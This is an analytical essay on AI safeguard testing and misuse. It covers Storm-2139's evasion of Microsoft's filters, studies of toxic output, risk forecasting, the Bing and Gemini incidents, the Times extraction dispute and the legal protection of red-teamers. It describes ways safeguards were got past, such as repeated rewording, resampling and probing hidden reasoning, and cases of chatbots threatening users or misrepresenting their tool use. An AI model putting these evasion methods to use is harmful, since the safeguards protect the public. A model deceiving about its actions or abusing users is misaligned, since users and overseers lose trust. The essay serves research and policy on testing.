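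OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) had already noted that malicious users increasingly seemed to be combining several models and tended to fit AI into their existing work. One developer's safeguards may still be worth having, because they can slow a criminal down or push him toward a worse tool. For requests like translation, though, a safeguard strict enough to stop scammers would also block many honest people.

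### Telling a researcher from a criminal

A researcher testing Microsoft's image filter would start much as Storm-2139's users did. Microsoft's investigators say the users revised blocked requests, shared what worked and tried thousands of times. The network's software recorded which requests the filter rejected, as a careful researcher's would. Michael McDonald, a data analyst at Microsoft, said the prompts and images made it very clear that the users meant "to skirt guardrails and produce images that were prohibited". A researcher testing the filter would also intend to do that, whether out of curiosity or concern.

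Researchers and criminals differ mostly in what happens after they get past a safeguard. A researcher needs a forbidden picture only as evidence that the filter failed, so she can stop after a few and keep them private. Storm-2139's users wanted the pictures themselves, and its providers wanted customers who would pay to make more. A researcher would normally tell the developer what she had found, while the providers had a financial reason to hope that Microsoft never fixed the flaw.

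A researcher can also often choose a test that harms nobody, such as the DEF CON contest that used a fake credit card number. But making a sexual picture of a real actress arguably wrongs her even if only the researcher and Microsoft ever see it, and good intentions do not amount to her consent.

Stolen access is the clearest sign of wrongdoing in the Storm-2139 case, and it is fairly easy to confirm because the customer can say that the requests weren't hers. But it can't be used to identify criminals in general, since OpenAI's description of the Cambodian scammers doesn't suggest that they had stolen their accounts. It also doesn't show what a thief wanted, since the three users who made nothing forbidden had stolen access too.

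A developer's logs contain the requests and the replies, but usually not what the person did next. Microsoft told the court that it monitors the Azure service with classifiers that rate how harmful each request and reply is. Other software looks for suspicious patterns, such as how often a customer's requests are harmful and how severe they are. Authorized employees may then review what the software flags. Microsoft keeps requests and replies for up to 30 days for this purpose, although some approved customers can turn the monitoring off.

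By these measures, a researcher could easily look worse than a scammer. A researcher testing a filter may send hundreds of severely harmful requests in an afternoon, while a scammer translating messages to a victim may send none that a classifier would flag. The lab that OpenAI reportedly cut off had this problem. Microsoft has not published how often its monitoring makes this kind of mistake.

Logs are more useful when criminals explain what they are doing. The scammers in Cambodia gave ChatGPT their reports on victims, including the amount they hoped to take from each one, and the user linked to Chinese law enforcement described entire campaigns to it. In both cases OpenAI learned far more from a routine request than it could have from a single attempted jailbreak. A more careful criminal would leave out such details or claim to be a researcher.

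Much of the evidence against Storm-2139 came from outside the logs. Microsoft found keys on a message board, seized a website and received tips from the network's members. Investigators also traced many of the AI-made pictures with the help of hidden labels that Microsoft attaches to them, even though the network's software could remove the labels.

A developer can sometimes tell a thief from a researcher by asking the customer. When Microsoft's reviewers confirm abuse, they email the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem. A customer whose key was stolen can report the theft, and a researcher who was testing the filter can describe her project. But Microsoft makes an exception for severe or recurring abuse, and a thorough test of a safeguard is likely to look both severe and recurring.

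## Toxic output without provocation and toxic output on demand

Storm-2139's users had to work to get the pictures they wanted, but language models can also produce harmful text that nobody asked for. Two years before ChatGPT came out, *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) measured this by giving five models the first halves of sentences from the web and counting how often their continuations were offensive.

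### What models wrote when nobody provoked them

The five models included OpenAI's GPT-1, GPT-2 and GPT-3. Nobody had trained them to refuse requests or hold a conversation, so the experiment shows what a model can learn from its training text before a developer adds safeguards.

Gehman and colleagues took their sentences from a public collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They scored the sentences with Perspective API, an automated tool that rates from 0 to 1 how likely a comment is to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and counted scores of 0.5 or higher as toxic. They picked 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the scale because a simple random sample would have contained few offensive ones. They cut each of the 100,000 sentences in half and used the first half as a prompt.

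They first gave the models no prompt, only the marker that signals the start of a text. Each model wrote 10,000 short passages. The researchers drew random batches and noted the highest toxicity score in each. In batches of 100, the highest score averaged above 0.5 for all five models. For GPT-2, a batch of 25 passages had a 33% chance of containing at least one toxic passage, which works out to about one toxic passage in 60.

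Next, each model wrote 25 continuations of every prompt. Even when the prompt was innocuous, the chance that at least one of the 25 would be toxic was between 44% and 60%, depending on the model. When the prompt was toxic, the chance rose to between 82% and 90%.

The figures for innocuous prompts don't measure the share of continuations that were toxic. GPT-2's was 48%, but a rate of 2.6% per continuation would have produced that figure if every prompt had carried the same risk. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-2 again and found that 4.2% of its outputs scored above 0.5 for toxicity.

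Half of the full sentences were toxic, but only about 22,000 of the prompts were, because the offensive part of a sentence often came in the second half. At least a third of the innocuous prompts must therefore have been the openings of sentences that were toxic as a whole. A model that had learned to continue web text realistically might well finish them with toxic text too. The results without a prompt don't have this problem, so they are better evidence that the models could produce toxic text unprovoked.

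The toxicity scoring was also imperfect. When Gehman and colleagues judged 100 of GPT-2's outputs themselves, they agreed with Perspective API 80% of the time. Such tools tend to overestimate toxicity in text that mentions a minority identity, such as "I'm a gay man".

Both the wording of a prompt and the training data can contribute to toxic text that nobody asked for. Some innocuous prompts led all five models to produce toxic text, and these prompts often contained an opening quotation mark or a phrase such as "full of". The researchers also found offensive material in the web text used to train GPT-2, including news articles shared in Reddit communities that were later banned. Training GPT-2 further on inoffensive text cut its figure for innocuous prompts from 48% to 23%, while a list of banned words reduced it only to 43%.

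The researchers were looking for toxic text but didn't ask the models for it. A tester can study spontaneous toxic output by imitating users who want something else.

### Measuring harmful output in ordinary use

A company with a popular chatbot can test a new model on records of what its users type, which are a better source of prompts than half-sentences from the web. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company does this. It takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last reply, and has the new model write a replacement. Another model then checks the replacements for specified kinds of bad behavior. The company uses the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model will misbehave after release.

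In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues test this method on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and check its forecasts against what happened after each release. The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or about 7. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4, on how often it would use a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search, was 21 times too low.

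OpenAI now publishes such forecasts when it releases a model. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts that about 8.6 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.6 Sol would break the company's harassment policy. For forbidden sexual content, the forecast was about 70 in 100,000, up from 50 for the previous model.

These rates cover all harmful output in ordinary use, including output that users asked for. OpenAI samples evenly from the eligible conversations, and some of those users were presumably trying to get abusive or sexual text, so the 8.6 replies probably include some that users wanted. Separating those out would require judging what each user wanted, which the text of a conversation often doesn't show.

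The sample also includes only conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and Williams and colleagues excluded business customers and conversations with attached files. The forecasts are for the model without its separate filters, so users may see fewer bad replies than forecast.

OpenAI reports its harder tests separately. One set uses real conversations in which earlier models answered poorly, and the company warns that error rates on these don't represent average use. Another set uses deliberate jailbreaks. In one jailbreak test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), an automated attacker gets a fixed number of attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. A model can therefore score worse simply because the attacker had more attempts. Anthropic also separates its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 by type of request.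 The model rarely refused harmless requests about sensitive topics, but it handled single harmful requests somewhat worse than other recent Claude models.

People disagree about which of these numbers matters. In *GPT-5.6*, the blogger thezvi doesn't much care whether someone can jailbreak a model into hateful statements, as long as these are rare in practice, and so welcomes the attention to ordinary use. This seems right for insults, but ordinary use would be a poor test of a safeguard against weapons instructions, because a single person who gets them could do enormous damage.

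### Who wanted the output, and who was exposed to it

Inie and colleagues interviewed early chatbot attackers, who kept drawing two distinctions. One was whether the user was trying to get something harmful, and the other was whether the user or someone else was exposed to the result. Together these suggest sorting the harms into four combinations, and the participants gave examples of each.

| | The user is exposed | Someone else is exposed |
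|---|---|---|
| **The user intends it** | Someone asks for a drug recipe | Someone uses a model to run phone scams |
| **The user does not intend it** | Someone describes their problems to a counseling chatbot, and it replies that they should kill themselves | A model's biased answers reinforce prejudice against a group of people |

The counseling example happened to one of the participants, who was testing the chatbot and had told it "nothing crazy".

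Inie and colleagues call the person exposed to the output the "subject" and avoid the word "victim" because the subject may be happy with the result, as when someone asks how to evade taxes and gets a useful answer. The tax authority might object to the same answer, so a case can belong in more than one box of the table.

Inie and colleagues use the two distinctions to argue that the effort needed to elicit a harmful output can greatly affect how serious one harm is but have little effect on another. If a tester goads a chatbot for twenty turns until it insults him, the insult is unlikely to hurt him much, because he expected it and worked for it. But if the chatbot reveals private information after twenty turns, the leak is still a serious problem because, they say, nobody can predict when the model will do it again.

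That reason alone doesn't separate the two cases, since nobody can predict the next insult either. The second distinction explains the difference better, because the insult reaches only the person who wanted it, while the private information belongs to someone who took no part in the conversation. The disclosure harms that person no matter how many turns it took or why the tester wanted the information.

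This fits several participants' doubts about the harm of offensive language. One was more worried about chatbots on social media, which people could trick into insulting others.

*Handling and Presenting Harmful Text in NLP Research* (Kirk, Birhane and colleagues, 2022) draws a similar but older distinction for a different purpose, as part of its guidelines for researchers who work with large collections of text. It calls harmful material "sought" if a researcher collects it on purpose, for instance to study hate speech, and "unsought" if she comes across it while working on something else. Sought material is usually more concentrated, but the researcher can prepare for it, whereas unsought material can catch her off guard. The tester who finally gets his insult has sought it, while the person talking to the counseling chatbot encounters harmful text unsought.

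Inie and colleagues point out that Kirk's distinction is about how someone came across a harmful result, whereas theirs is about what the user was trying to do, even if the attempt fails. The difference matters for norms because a person can try to get something dangerous and be refused. Kirk's distinction doesn't cover that case, since no one has encountered any harmful text, but a developer might still want to know about the attempt.

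Kirk and colleagues also count the people a text describes and the people who later read research about it among those at risk. For example, a racist joke that a tester coaxes out of a chatbot can bother someone who reads it in the published results, even if it doesn't bother the tester.

Prompt injection doesn't fit neatly into either scheme. The user didn't seek the harmful output, so to her it is spontaneous. But an outsider set out to cause it, and a company that treated it as a random malfunction would look for the wrong remedy.

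### A one-in-a-million failure and a patient attacker

A made-up example shows how far apart the risks of spontaneous and induced output can be. Suppose a chatbot produces abuse that nobody sought in one of every million ordinary conversations. Over 100 million conversations, the expected number of cases is

100,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 100.

The actual number would vary by chance but would usually fall between 80 and 120. A tester who read 10,000 of the conversations would have about a 1% chance of finding even one case.

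Now suppose that an attacker wants abuse from the same chatbot and has a method that works 1% of the time. Each try fails with probability 0.99. If the tries are independent, the chance that all 300 of them fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times, or about 5%. The attacker's chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − 0.01)^300 ≈ 95%.

He would have an even chance of success after only 69 tries.

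Someone who knew only the first figure would badly underestimate the attacker, because 300 tries at odds of one in a million would give him a 0.03% chance of success. Applying the second figure, a 1% failure rate, to 100 million conversations would overestimate the cases of abuse, giving a million instead of 100.

The two figures are so different because they describe different inputs. The first is an average over everything that ordinary people type, while the second describes one input that the attacker chose because it works. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, make this precise. They give every prompt its own "elicitation probability", the chance that a reply to that prompt will show some particular bad behavior. If people send *n* prompts with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the chance of at least one bad reply is

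1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Jones and colleagues call this the aggregate risk. They use "worst-query risk" for the largest probability among the prompts, which is closer to what an attacker cares about.

Two models can produce abuse at the same average rate but have very different worst cases. If every prompt had a one-in-a-million chance of producing abuse, an attacker would gain nothing by choosing his words carefully. If one prompt in every million produced abuse every time and the others never did, the average would be the same, but an attacker who found that prompt would succeed immediately. Ordinary users might never type anything like it, in which case their conversations would not reveal the weakness.

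A developer can learn something about the worst prompts from a small test if the test prompts resemble the ones people will use later. Jones and colleagues found that the largest probabilities grow predictably as the number of prompts increases. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. But the additional prompts came from the same source, which made the risk easier to forecast than it would be for prompts invented by a determined attacker.

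The formula for the attacker holds only if the tries are independent, and they may not be. Suppose "a 1% chance" means one attack in a hundred always works and the other 99 never do. Repeating a single attack 300 times would then leave the attacker's chance at 1%, so he would have to try different attacks to improve it. The developer might also close his account long before the 300th try, or the attacker might learn from his failures and succeed sooner.

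For some models, though, repeating a harmful request can be enough to get a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent five small models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak and drew 10,000 replies to each request. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most predictable reply, but 74% of them got at least one harmful answer over 10,000 random replies. Anyone can download these models, and there were no filters or account bans around them. Rewording a request, even without trying to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

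Drawing 10,000 replies to every request takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues also developed a method that needs fewer. They alter a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, then correct for this by weighting each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to write it compared with the copy. If the copy is 100 times as likely as the original to write an answer, that answer counts as one hundredth of a case. With this method, they could estimate a risk of about one in 10,000 from 500 replies. The method requires access to the model's inner workings, so someone with only a chat window can't use it.

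Some evidence from a commercial product also suggests that difficult tests are a poor guide to ordinary use. Williams and colleagues examined 13 cases in which a kind of forbidden content became much more or less common after the release of a new ChatGPT model. OpenAI's difficult prompts had correctly predicted the direction of the change in 7 cases, about as often as chance would. Replaying ordinary conversations predicted it correctly in 12. The sample is small, and the difficult prompts came from real conversations, so they differ somewhat from jailbreaks. But if even these prompts can't predict ordinary behavior, there is little reason to expect that more artificial attacks would.

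Replaying conversations can't replace the attacks, however. OpenAI says it doesn't expect the method to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. The failure in the made-up example would be too rare to measure this way, even though it would affect about 100 conversations.

### Bing's chatbot in February 2023

Real incidents are harder to sort than made-up ones, partly because people can disagree about what the user was trying to do. Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine on February 7, 2023, and within days users were posting conversations in which it insulted and threatened them.

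Some of these users seem to have done very little to provoke it. One asked where he could see the film *Avatar: The Way of Water*. The chatbot insisted that the year was still 2022 and the film had not come out yet. When he corrected it, it told him he had "not been a good user".

The most famous conversation is harder to classify. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, talked to the chatbot for about two hours and deliberately steered it toward strange subjects. He asked it about its "shadow self", the psychologist Carl Jung's term for the part of the personality that people hide, and it answered with dark fantasies. Roose had more or less asked for these, so they were induced. But the chatbot then declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife, which he hadn't sought, and it kept returning to this when he tried to change the subject.

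Microsoft emphasized the users' part in Bing Chat's unintended answers. In *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the product's first week, the company said that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model, and that users could provoke it into answers that didn't fit its intended tone. The model also sometimes copied the tone of the questions. According to TechSpot's *Microsoft on what it learned in the first seven days of testing Bing Chat*, this took a lot of prompting, so Microsoft didn't expect everyone to run into it.

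Microsoft nevertheless applied its remedy to everyone. In a second post, also headed *The new Bing & Edge*, it announced limits of five turns per conversation and 50 turns per user per day. It said only about 1% of conversations contained 50 or more messages, but 1% of a million conversations is 10,000, so a problem confined to very long conversations could still have reached many people. Limiting length makes sense only if length was part of the cause, whatever users intended. The Associated Press (2023) reported that Microsoft began adding the chatbot to its phone apps less than a week after these changes.

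### Gemini's message to a student in November 2024

Google's chatbot Gemini produced a clearer case of spontaneous toxic output. In November 2024, CBS News reported that Vidhay Reddy, a 29-year-old graduate student in Michigan, was using it for homework about the problems of aging adults. After a series of ordinary questions, Gemini produced a message that called him a burden on society and ended by asking him to die. Reddy and his sister, who was sitting next to him, both said the message frightened them.

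Google called the reply an example of the nonsensical answers that language models sometimes give. It said the message had violated its policies and that it had acted to prevent similar ones.

Reddy had shared a link to the conversation, and some people who read it suspected that he had provoked the message in a way the transcript didn't show. The visible questions gave no sign of this, but the charge would be difficult to disprove in any such case, because a user who gets shocking output by accident may present the same transcript as one who hides how he got it.

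If the transcript is complete, the case belongs with the counseling chatbot in the table, because Reddy was exposed to the message without having tried to get it. Such messages matter even though they are rare, because people who use a chatbot for homework can't prepare themselves for one, and some of them may already be thinking about suicide. A single case can't show how rare the messages are, because even an extremely reliable chatbot would probably produce a few in hundreds of millions of conversations, and the people who received them would be the most likely to publish what they saw.

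### Whether The New York Times "hacked" ChatGPT

In the third dispute, everyone agrees that the user sought the output. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for copying its articles without permission to train their models. As evidence, its complaint included about 100 examples in which GPT-4 reproduced long passages from them almost word for word.

In February 2024, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss parts of the lawsuit. It claimed in its filing that the Times had "paid someone to hack OpenAI's products" and had needed tens of thousands of attempts to get these results. It said the prompts were deceptive and broke its terms of use, and that ordinary people don't use ChatGPT this way. OpenAI had already described such copying as a rare bug that it was working to eliminate.

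Ian Crosby, a lawyer for the Times, replied that what OpenAI called hacking was simply using OpenAI's products to look for evidence of copying. The newspaper said it had given the model the opening words or sentences of Times articles and let it continue. Gehman and colleagues did something similar with their half-sentences, but the Times wanted one particular continuation.

"Hacking" is a misleading word for this, because OpenAI's complaint was about the prompts the Times had typed. OpenAI didn't accuse the newspaper of stealing an account or breaking into a computer, as Microsoft accused Storm-2139's members of doing.

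The two sides were also arguing about different questions. If OpenAI was right about the number of attempts, the examples are weak evidence of how often ordinary readers get free articles from ChatGPT. But the Times also wanted to show that OpenAI had copied its work, and a single long passage may be enough for that, since a model is very unlikely to reproduce hundreds of words of an article that wasn't in its training data. Output that is hard to extract can therefore be good evidence of what a model contains, even if the model rarely produces it in normal use.

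In the spring of 2025, Judge Sidney Stein dismissed some of the lesser claims but let the main copyright claims go ahead. The courts have combined the case with similar lawsuits by authors and other publishers, and it was still pending in November 2026.

### Whether to blame the user or the developer

OpenAI's filing relies on the common view that users are responsible for output they worked to get. The model would never have produced the output if someone hadn't spent hours trying, and if that person is also the only one who sees it, it is hard to say how the developer wronged them. Bounty rules that exclude rude language reflect much the same view.

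The opposing view is that the developer is responsible because it released a system that could produce toxic output. The developer chose the training text, decided when the model was ready and makes money from it. It is also the only party that can repair the model. A company with 100 million conversations can predict that a one-in-a-million failure will happen about 100 times, though it can't know to whom. Reddy took this view, telling CBS News that a person who threatened someone might face consequences and that technology companies should be accountable for such incidents too.

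The developer's responsibility for unprovoked toxic output is fairly clear, because the user did nothing except use the product. If the developer took reasonable care, the rarity of such output may be a good excuse, but it doesn't make the user responsible.

Responsibility is harder to assign when a user induces the toxic output. If developers were responsible for anything users could extract, no company could release a language model, since testers have eventually found ways past the safeguards of nearly every system they have studied closely. A developer that tried to meet this standard would have to refuse a great many harmless requests. But a user's bad intentions don't completely excuse the developer when someone else is harmed. A person who loses her savings to a scammer has a reasonable complaint against a company whose model would write the scam for anyone who asked, even though the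 scammer deserves most of the blame.

Two useful questions are therefore how much work the user had to do and who got hurt. A model that gives out private information in response to one plain question reflects badly on its developer. If an expert needed tens of thousands of attempts to extract the information, the developer has a better defense, but should still fix the flaw once it knows about it. Neither question requires guessing the user's motives, which developers often can't determine.

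The terms of use are a worse guide. OpenAI said the Times's prompts violated its terms, but a university researcher who used the same prompts to study how models memorize text would also violate them.

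## Testing without permission: the safe harbor proposal of 2024

In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues, a group of 23 people from MIT, Princeton, Stanford and other institutions, asked AI developers to offer a safe harbor to researchers whose tests break the terms of use. Developers would promise not to sue or ban people who test models in good faith. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the idea, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025).

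The proposal's definition of good faith comes from the US Department of Justice. Roughly, a good-faith tester tries only to find or fix a flaw, takes care not to hurt anyone, and uses what she learns mainly to make systems safer. The department wrote it for security flaws, and Longpre and colleagues extended it to any output that a developer's usage policy forbids, such as hate speech.

### How rules against misuse affect testers

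At the time, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others all prohibited users from getting around safeguards. Such a rule lets a developer close a scammer's account without proving a crime. Many of these companies said they welcomed outside research, but they didn't explain when testing a safeguard would be acceptable.

Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers who had lost their accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, but they kept most of the details private to protect the people involved. In the case they describe, Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist, Reid Southen, without warning or explanation while he was investigating whether its image generator plagiarized other people's work. Suspended users didn't get refunds, so the costs could quickly reach hundreds of dollars. Midjourney also warned in its terms that if users knowingly infringed a copyright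 at the company's expense, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

A ban can disrupt more than one of a researcher's projects, because she may need the same account for her other work. Longpre and colleagues report that some researchers chose tamer tests to avoid bans, such as asking for offensive text rather than offensive pictures. Others showed their findings only to close contacts. Many preferred to test Meta's Llama models, which they could download and run on their own computers without an account that anyone could close.

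This evidence comes from informal conversations among people already doing safety research, so it can't show how common these problems were, and it leaves out anyone the rules had scared away entirely. The risk also varied, since the researchers found that OpenAI often enforced its policy loosely.

### What seven developers promised

Longpre and colleagues reviewed the policies of seven developers in early 2024. The table shows what they found about legal protection and account bans.

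| Developer | Legal promise to testers | Explained why it blocked a user | Offered an appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research, and later some safety research | No | Yes |
| Google | None | Partly | No |
| Anthropic | Security research only | No | No |
| Inflection | None | Partly | Yes |
| Meta | Security research only | No | No |
| Midjourney | None | No | Yes |
| Cohere | Permission to attack the model, but no promise not to sue | No | No |

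"Security research" here meant looking for traditional flaws, such as a way into someone else's account, and didn't include jailbreaking a model to see whether it would write misinformation. Anthropic and Meta also reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, so either company could have ruled against a researcher whose findings embarrassed it.

Cohere let people attack its model if they immediately reported any forbidden output and used that output only to document the attack. OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "academic model safety research" after reading a draft of the proposal, but Longpre and colleagues thought the scope of the phrase was still unclear.

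Several leading companies had pledged at the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report problems. In February 2025, Stanford HAI, a research institute where some of the proposal's authors worked, still described the results as uneven. Companies sometimes paid for reports of security flaws, but few gave safety researchers firm protection.

### A promise not to sue and a promise not to ban

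The proposal has a legal half and a technical half, because a researcher who is safe from lawsuits can still lose her account.

Under the legal half of the proposal, a developer would promise not to sue good-faith testers under the main US anti-hacking law or the part of copyright law that protects digital locks, and would waive any terms of use that forbade the research. If someone else sued a researcher, the developer would make it known that she had acted in good faith. The developer couldn't be the only judge of her good faith, and she could defend her conduct in court.

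The technical half is harder to put into practice, and Longpre and colleagues suggest two ways of doing it.

One option in the proposal is to let trusted institutions approve researchers in advance. A university or nonprofit would have its own API key, decide who could use it, and answer for any misuse. Meta had already tried something similar with its social media data, using the University of Michigan as an intermediary. The proposal suggests starting with the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US program that gives researchers access to computing power and data.

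The other option is to review bans afterward. A researcher would register her plan before starting, listing her institution, API key, schedule and the forbidden topics she wanted to test. If the developer's software flagged an account, employees would look for a registered plan and could suspend the account if there was none. Otherwise they would check that the researcher belonged to a recognized institution, that her requests matched her plan, and that she hadn't broken the rules on reporting flaws. If they still suspended her, they would tell her institution why. She could then appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer who had to decide within a fixed time, such as 30 days.

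The safe harbor also requires researchers to test only the systems the developer has opened to testing, report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They must not disrupt the service or invade anyone's privacy. A researcher who comes across another person's data must stop, report it, and delete her copies.

Many of the early chatbot attackers Inie and colleagues interviewed would have gained only half of this protection. The legal promise could cover a hobbyist who reported what he found, because it depends on how people behave. But the registration plan depends partly on where people work, so a hobbyist without an institution could still lose his account.

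### Whether attackers could claim the same protection

Longpre and colleagues argue that criminals couldn't get the legal protection just by calling themselves researchers, because it would depend on what they had done. Anyone who broke the law or ignored the reporting rules would lose it. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which had earlier proposed a similar safe harbor for research on social media, makes the same argument in its published summary of the plan.

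This is a good answer as far as lawsuits are concerned. The members of Storm-2139, the network that resold access to Microsoft's AI services, couldn't have qualified for the safe harbor, since they used stolen keys and didn't intend to report the flaws they exploited.

It is a weaker answer for account bans. A developer has to decide whether to close an account while the requests are still arriving, before it can know what the person will do with the replies. If the person wants instructions for a weapon, a later investigation may come too late. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that telling researchers from criminals is the main difficulty with the technical half of the proposal. They expect registration and appeals to screen out the vast majority of malicious users, presumably because few criminals could persuade a university to vouch for them.

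Longpre and colleagues also argue that the existing rules deter the wrong people. Criminals have little reason to obey terms of service, while researchers who want to keep their accounts avoid investigating the flaws that criminals exploit. This is plausible, but they concede that nobody has measured the tradeoff and that it deserves more study.

### OpenAI's warnings about o1

Six months after the proposal, OpenAI began warning people who asked too many questions about its new model, o1. The model works through a problem in writing before it answers, but OpenAI shows users only a filtered version of this reasoning, and some users tried to get the full version.

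PC Gamer's *Please halt this activity* reported that OpenAI had sent users emails telling them to stop and threatening to take away their access to the model. One user said that just including the words "reasoning trace" in a prompt triggered the warning. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at Scale AI, got the warning in the chat window after he told the model *not* to tell him about its reasoning trace. OpenAI's software therefore seems to have reacted to the phrase regardless of what he wanted.

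Marco Figueroa of Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, also got an email. He had been trying to jailbreak the model for research and complained that he was now "on the get banned list", according to 80 Level's *OpenAI Threatens People Who Try to Probe New ChatGPT Models*. It isn't clear whether the safe harbor that OpenAI had widened eight months earlier covered him.

OpenAI had given both a safety reason and a commercial one for hiding the reasoning. Willison's *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* quotes the company's explanation that it might someday want to check the reasoning for signs that the model was manipulating a user. For this to work, OpenAI said, it couldn't train the model to make its reasoning comply with company policy, so the reasoning might contain things the company didn't want to show people. OpenAI also mentioned "competitive advantage".

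The safety reason may justify hiding the text, but it doesn't follow that OpenAI should threaten researchers who check how well it is hidden. The commercial reason conflicts with the safe harbor proposal, under which a company would promise not to restrict research just because it was against the company's interests. But Longpre and colleagues recognized that companies would want to protect their trade secrets, and they left open how to balance that against the promise.

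These reports come from a few users who posted about their experiences, and they describe warnings, not bans or lawsuits. A warning can still stop someone who depends on their account from testing. OpenAI's help page *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?* lists prompts that conflict with the company's usage guidelines as a common reason for a warning, and a safeguard test normally consists of such prompts.

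### The anti-hacking law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Microsoft invoked against Storm-2139, covers people who exceed their access as well as those who have none. Companies can sue under it, and the government can bring criminal charges. Breaking into OpenAI's servers clearly violates the act, but it is less clear how the act applies to someone who uses her own account to type a prompt that the terms of use forbid. Longpre and colleagues note that the legal analysis is complicated, but they consider the legal risk real because companies have used the act against security researchers before.

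In 2022, the Department of Justice announced that prosecutors should not bring charges over good-faith security research. This policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it may not cover many tests of language models. As the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* explains, checking a model for discrimination or inaccurate answers isn't necessarily "security" work.

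HackerOne asked the department to explain how the policy applied to AI. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reported in January 2026 that the department had not done so. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told the outlet that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

### Copyright law and jailbreak prompts

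Section 1201 of US copyright law prohibits bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, which can include software. Congress passed it in 1998, largely out of concern about digital piracy. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Copyright Office, and security researchers already have one.

In 2023 a petitioner named Jonathan Weiss asked for another exemption, to let people study bias in AI models. Academics and the Hacking Policy Council, an advocacy group, supported a broader version covering research on whether AI systems are trustworthy. Organizations that control the copy protection on DVDs and Blu-ray discs were among the opponents. They worried that the exemption would help pirates.

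The U.S. Copyright Office advised against the exemption in October 2024, and the Librarian of Congress refused it, but the office's reasons were mostly favorable to researchers. In *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the office's head, Shira Perlmutter, concluded that the testing methods researchers had described probably didn't violate section 1201.

Supporters of the exemption had described researchers who opened new accounts after a ban. Perlmutter reasoned that these researchers still enter a valid password, and most courts that had considered the question didn't count using a valid password without permission as bypassing an access control. Hacking the login system itself could be different.

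Researchers also sometimes avoid rate limits, which restrict how many requests a user can send in a given time. They can wait longer between requests, which Perlmutter considered closer to obeying the limit than evading it. She thought switching between internet addresses was probably not a violation either.

As for jailbreaks, Perlmutter found that a model's safeguards don't work like a lock in the sense the law requires, because users don't have to supply anything like a password and can enter an almost unlimited variety of prompts. She added that the system doesn't seem to process a jailbreak prompt differently from any other, so the user hasn't disabled or bypassed anything technical.

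Perlmutter also doubted that an exemption would help, because companies could still close researchers' accounts. She quoted Longpre and colleagues' own argument that legal protection doesn't prevent suspensions. A study of jailbreaks had left the Chinese chatbot Ernie out of its main experiments because its developer, Baidu, suspended accounts after repeated failed attempts. She accepted this as some evidence that bans hinder research, but it didn't show that anyone was afraid of section 1201. The same researchers had tested OpenAI's, Microsoft's and Google's chatbots without reporting any trouble. Southen, the artist whom Midjourney banned, had opened two more accounts and finished his project, although the company banned those accounts too.

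Perlmutter found no specific example of anyone abandoning research because of section 1201. She also feared that an exemption might imply that similar testing outside its terms was illegal.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which the Copyright Office must consult, agreed with the Register of Copyrights about new accounts and rate limits but still supported an exemption. It thought a researcher could break the law by using a jailbreak to obtain a system prompt that the developer had trained the model to keep secret. It also gave more weight than she did to academics who said the law discouraged their research.

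In refusing the exemption, the Copyright Office said only that section 1201 was the wrong law to apply. It did not approve of researchers who break a company's terms. Suzy Wilson of the office stressed that the refusal was "not a statement by us regarding the underlying policy", according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

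A researcher facing a lawsuit could cite this reasoning, as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law points out, but an exemption would have been safer. Perlmutter based her conclusions on the evidence the two sides submitted, and a court could disagree. The question came up again two months later, when Microsoft sued Storm-2139's members partly for getting around its content filters. Her reasoning would seem unfavorable to that claim if the users had only reworded their requests, but they also relied on stolen keys and specially written software. Her reasoning doesn't affect Microsoft's separate claim that using the keys was unauthorized access.

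### When the test itself is a crime

Good intentions offer much less protection to a researcher testing whether an image generator can produce child sexual abuse material. US federal law makes it a crime to knowingly produce or possess such images, with no general exception for research. A successful test could leave her holding illegal material, so she may not be able to run the most direct experiment, even if she plans to report the result immediately and show the images to nobody.

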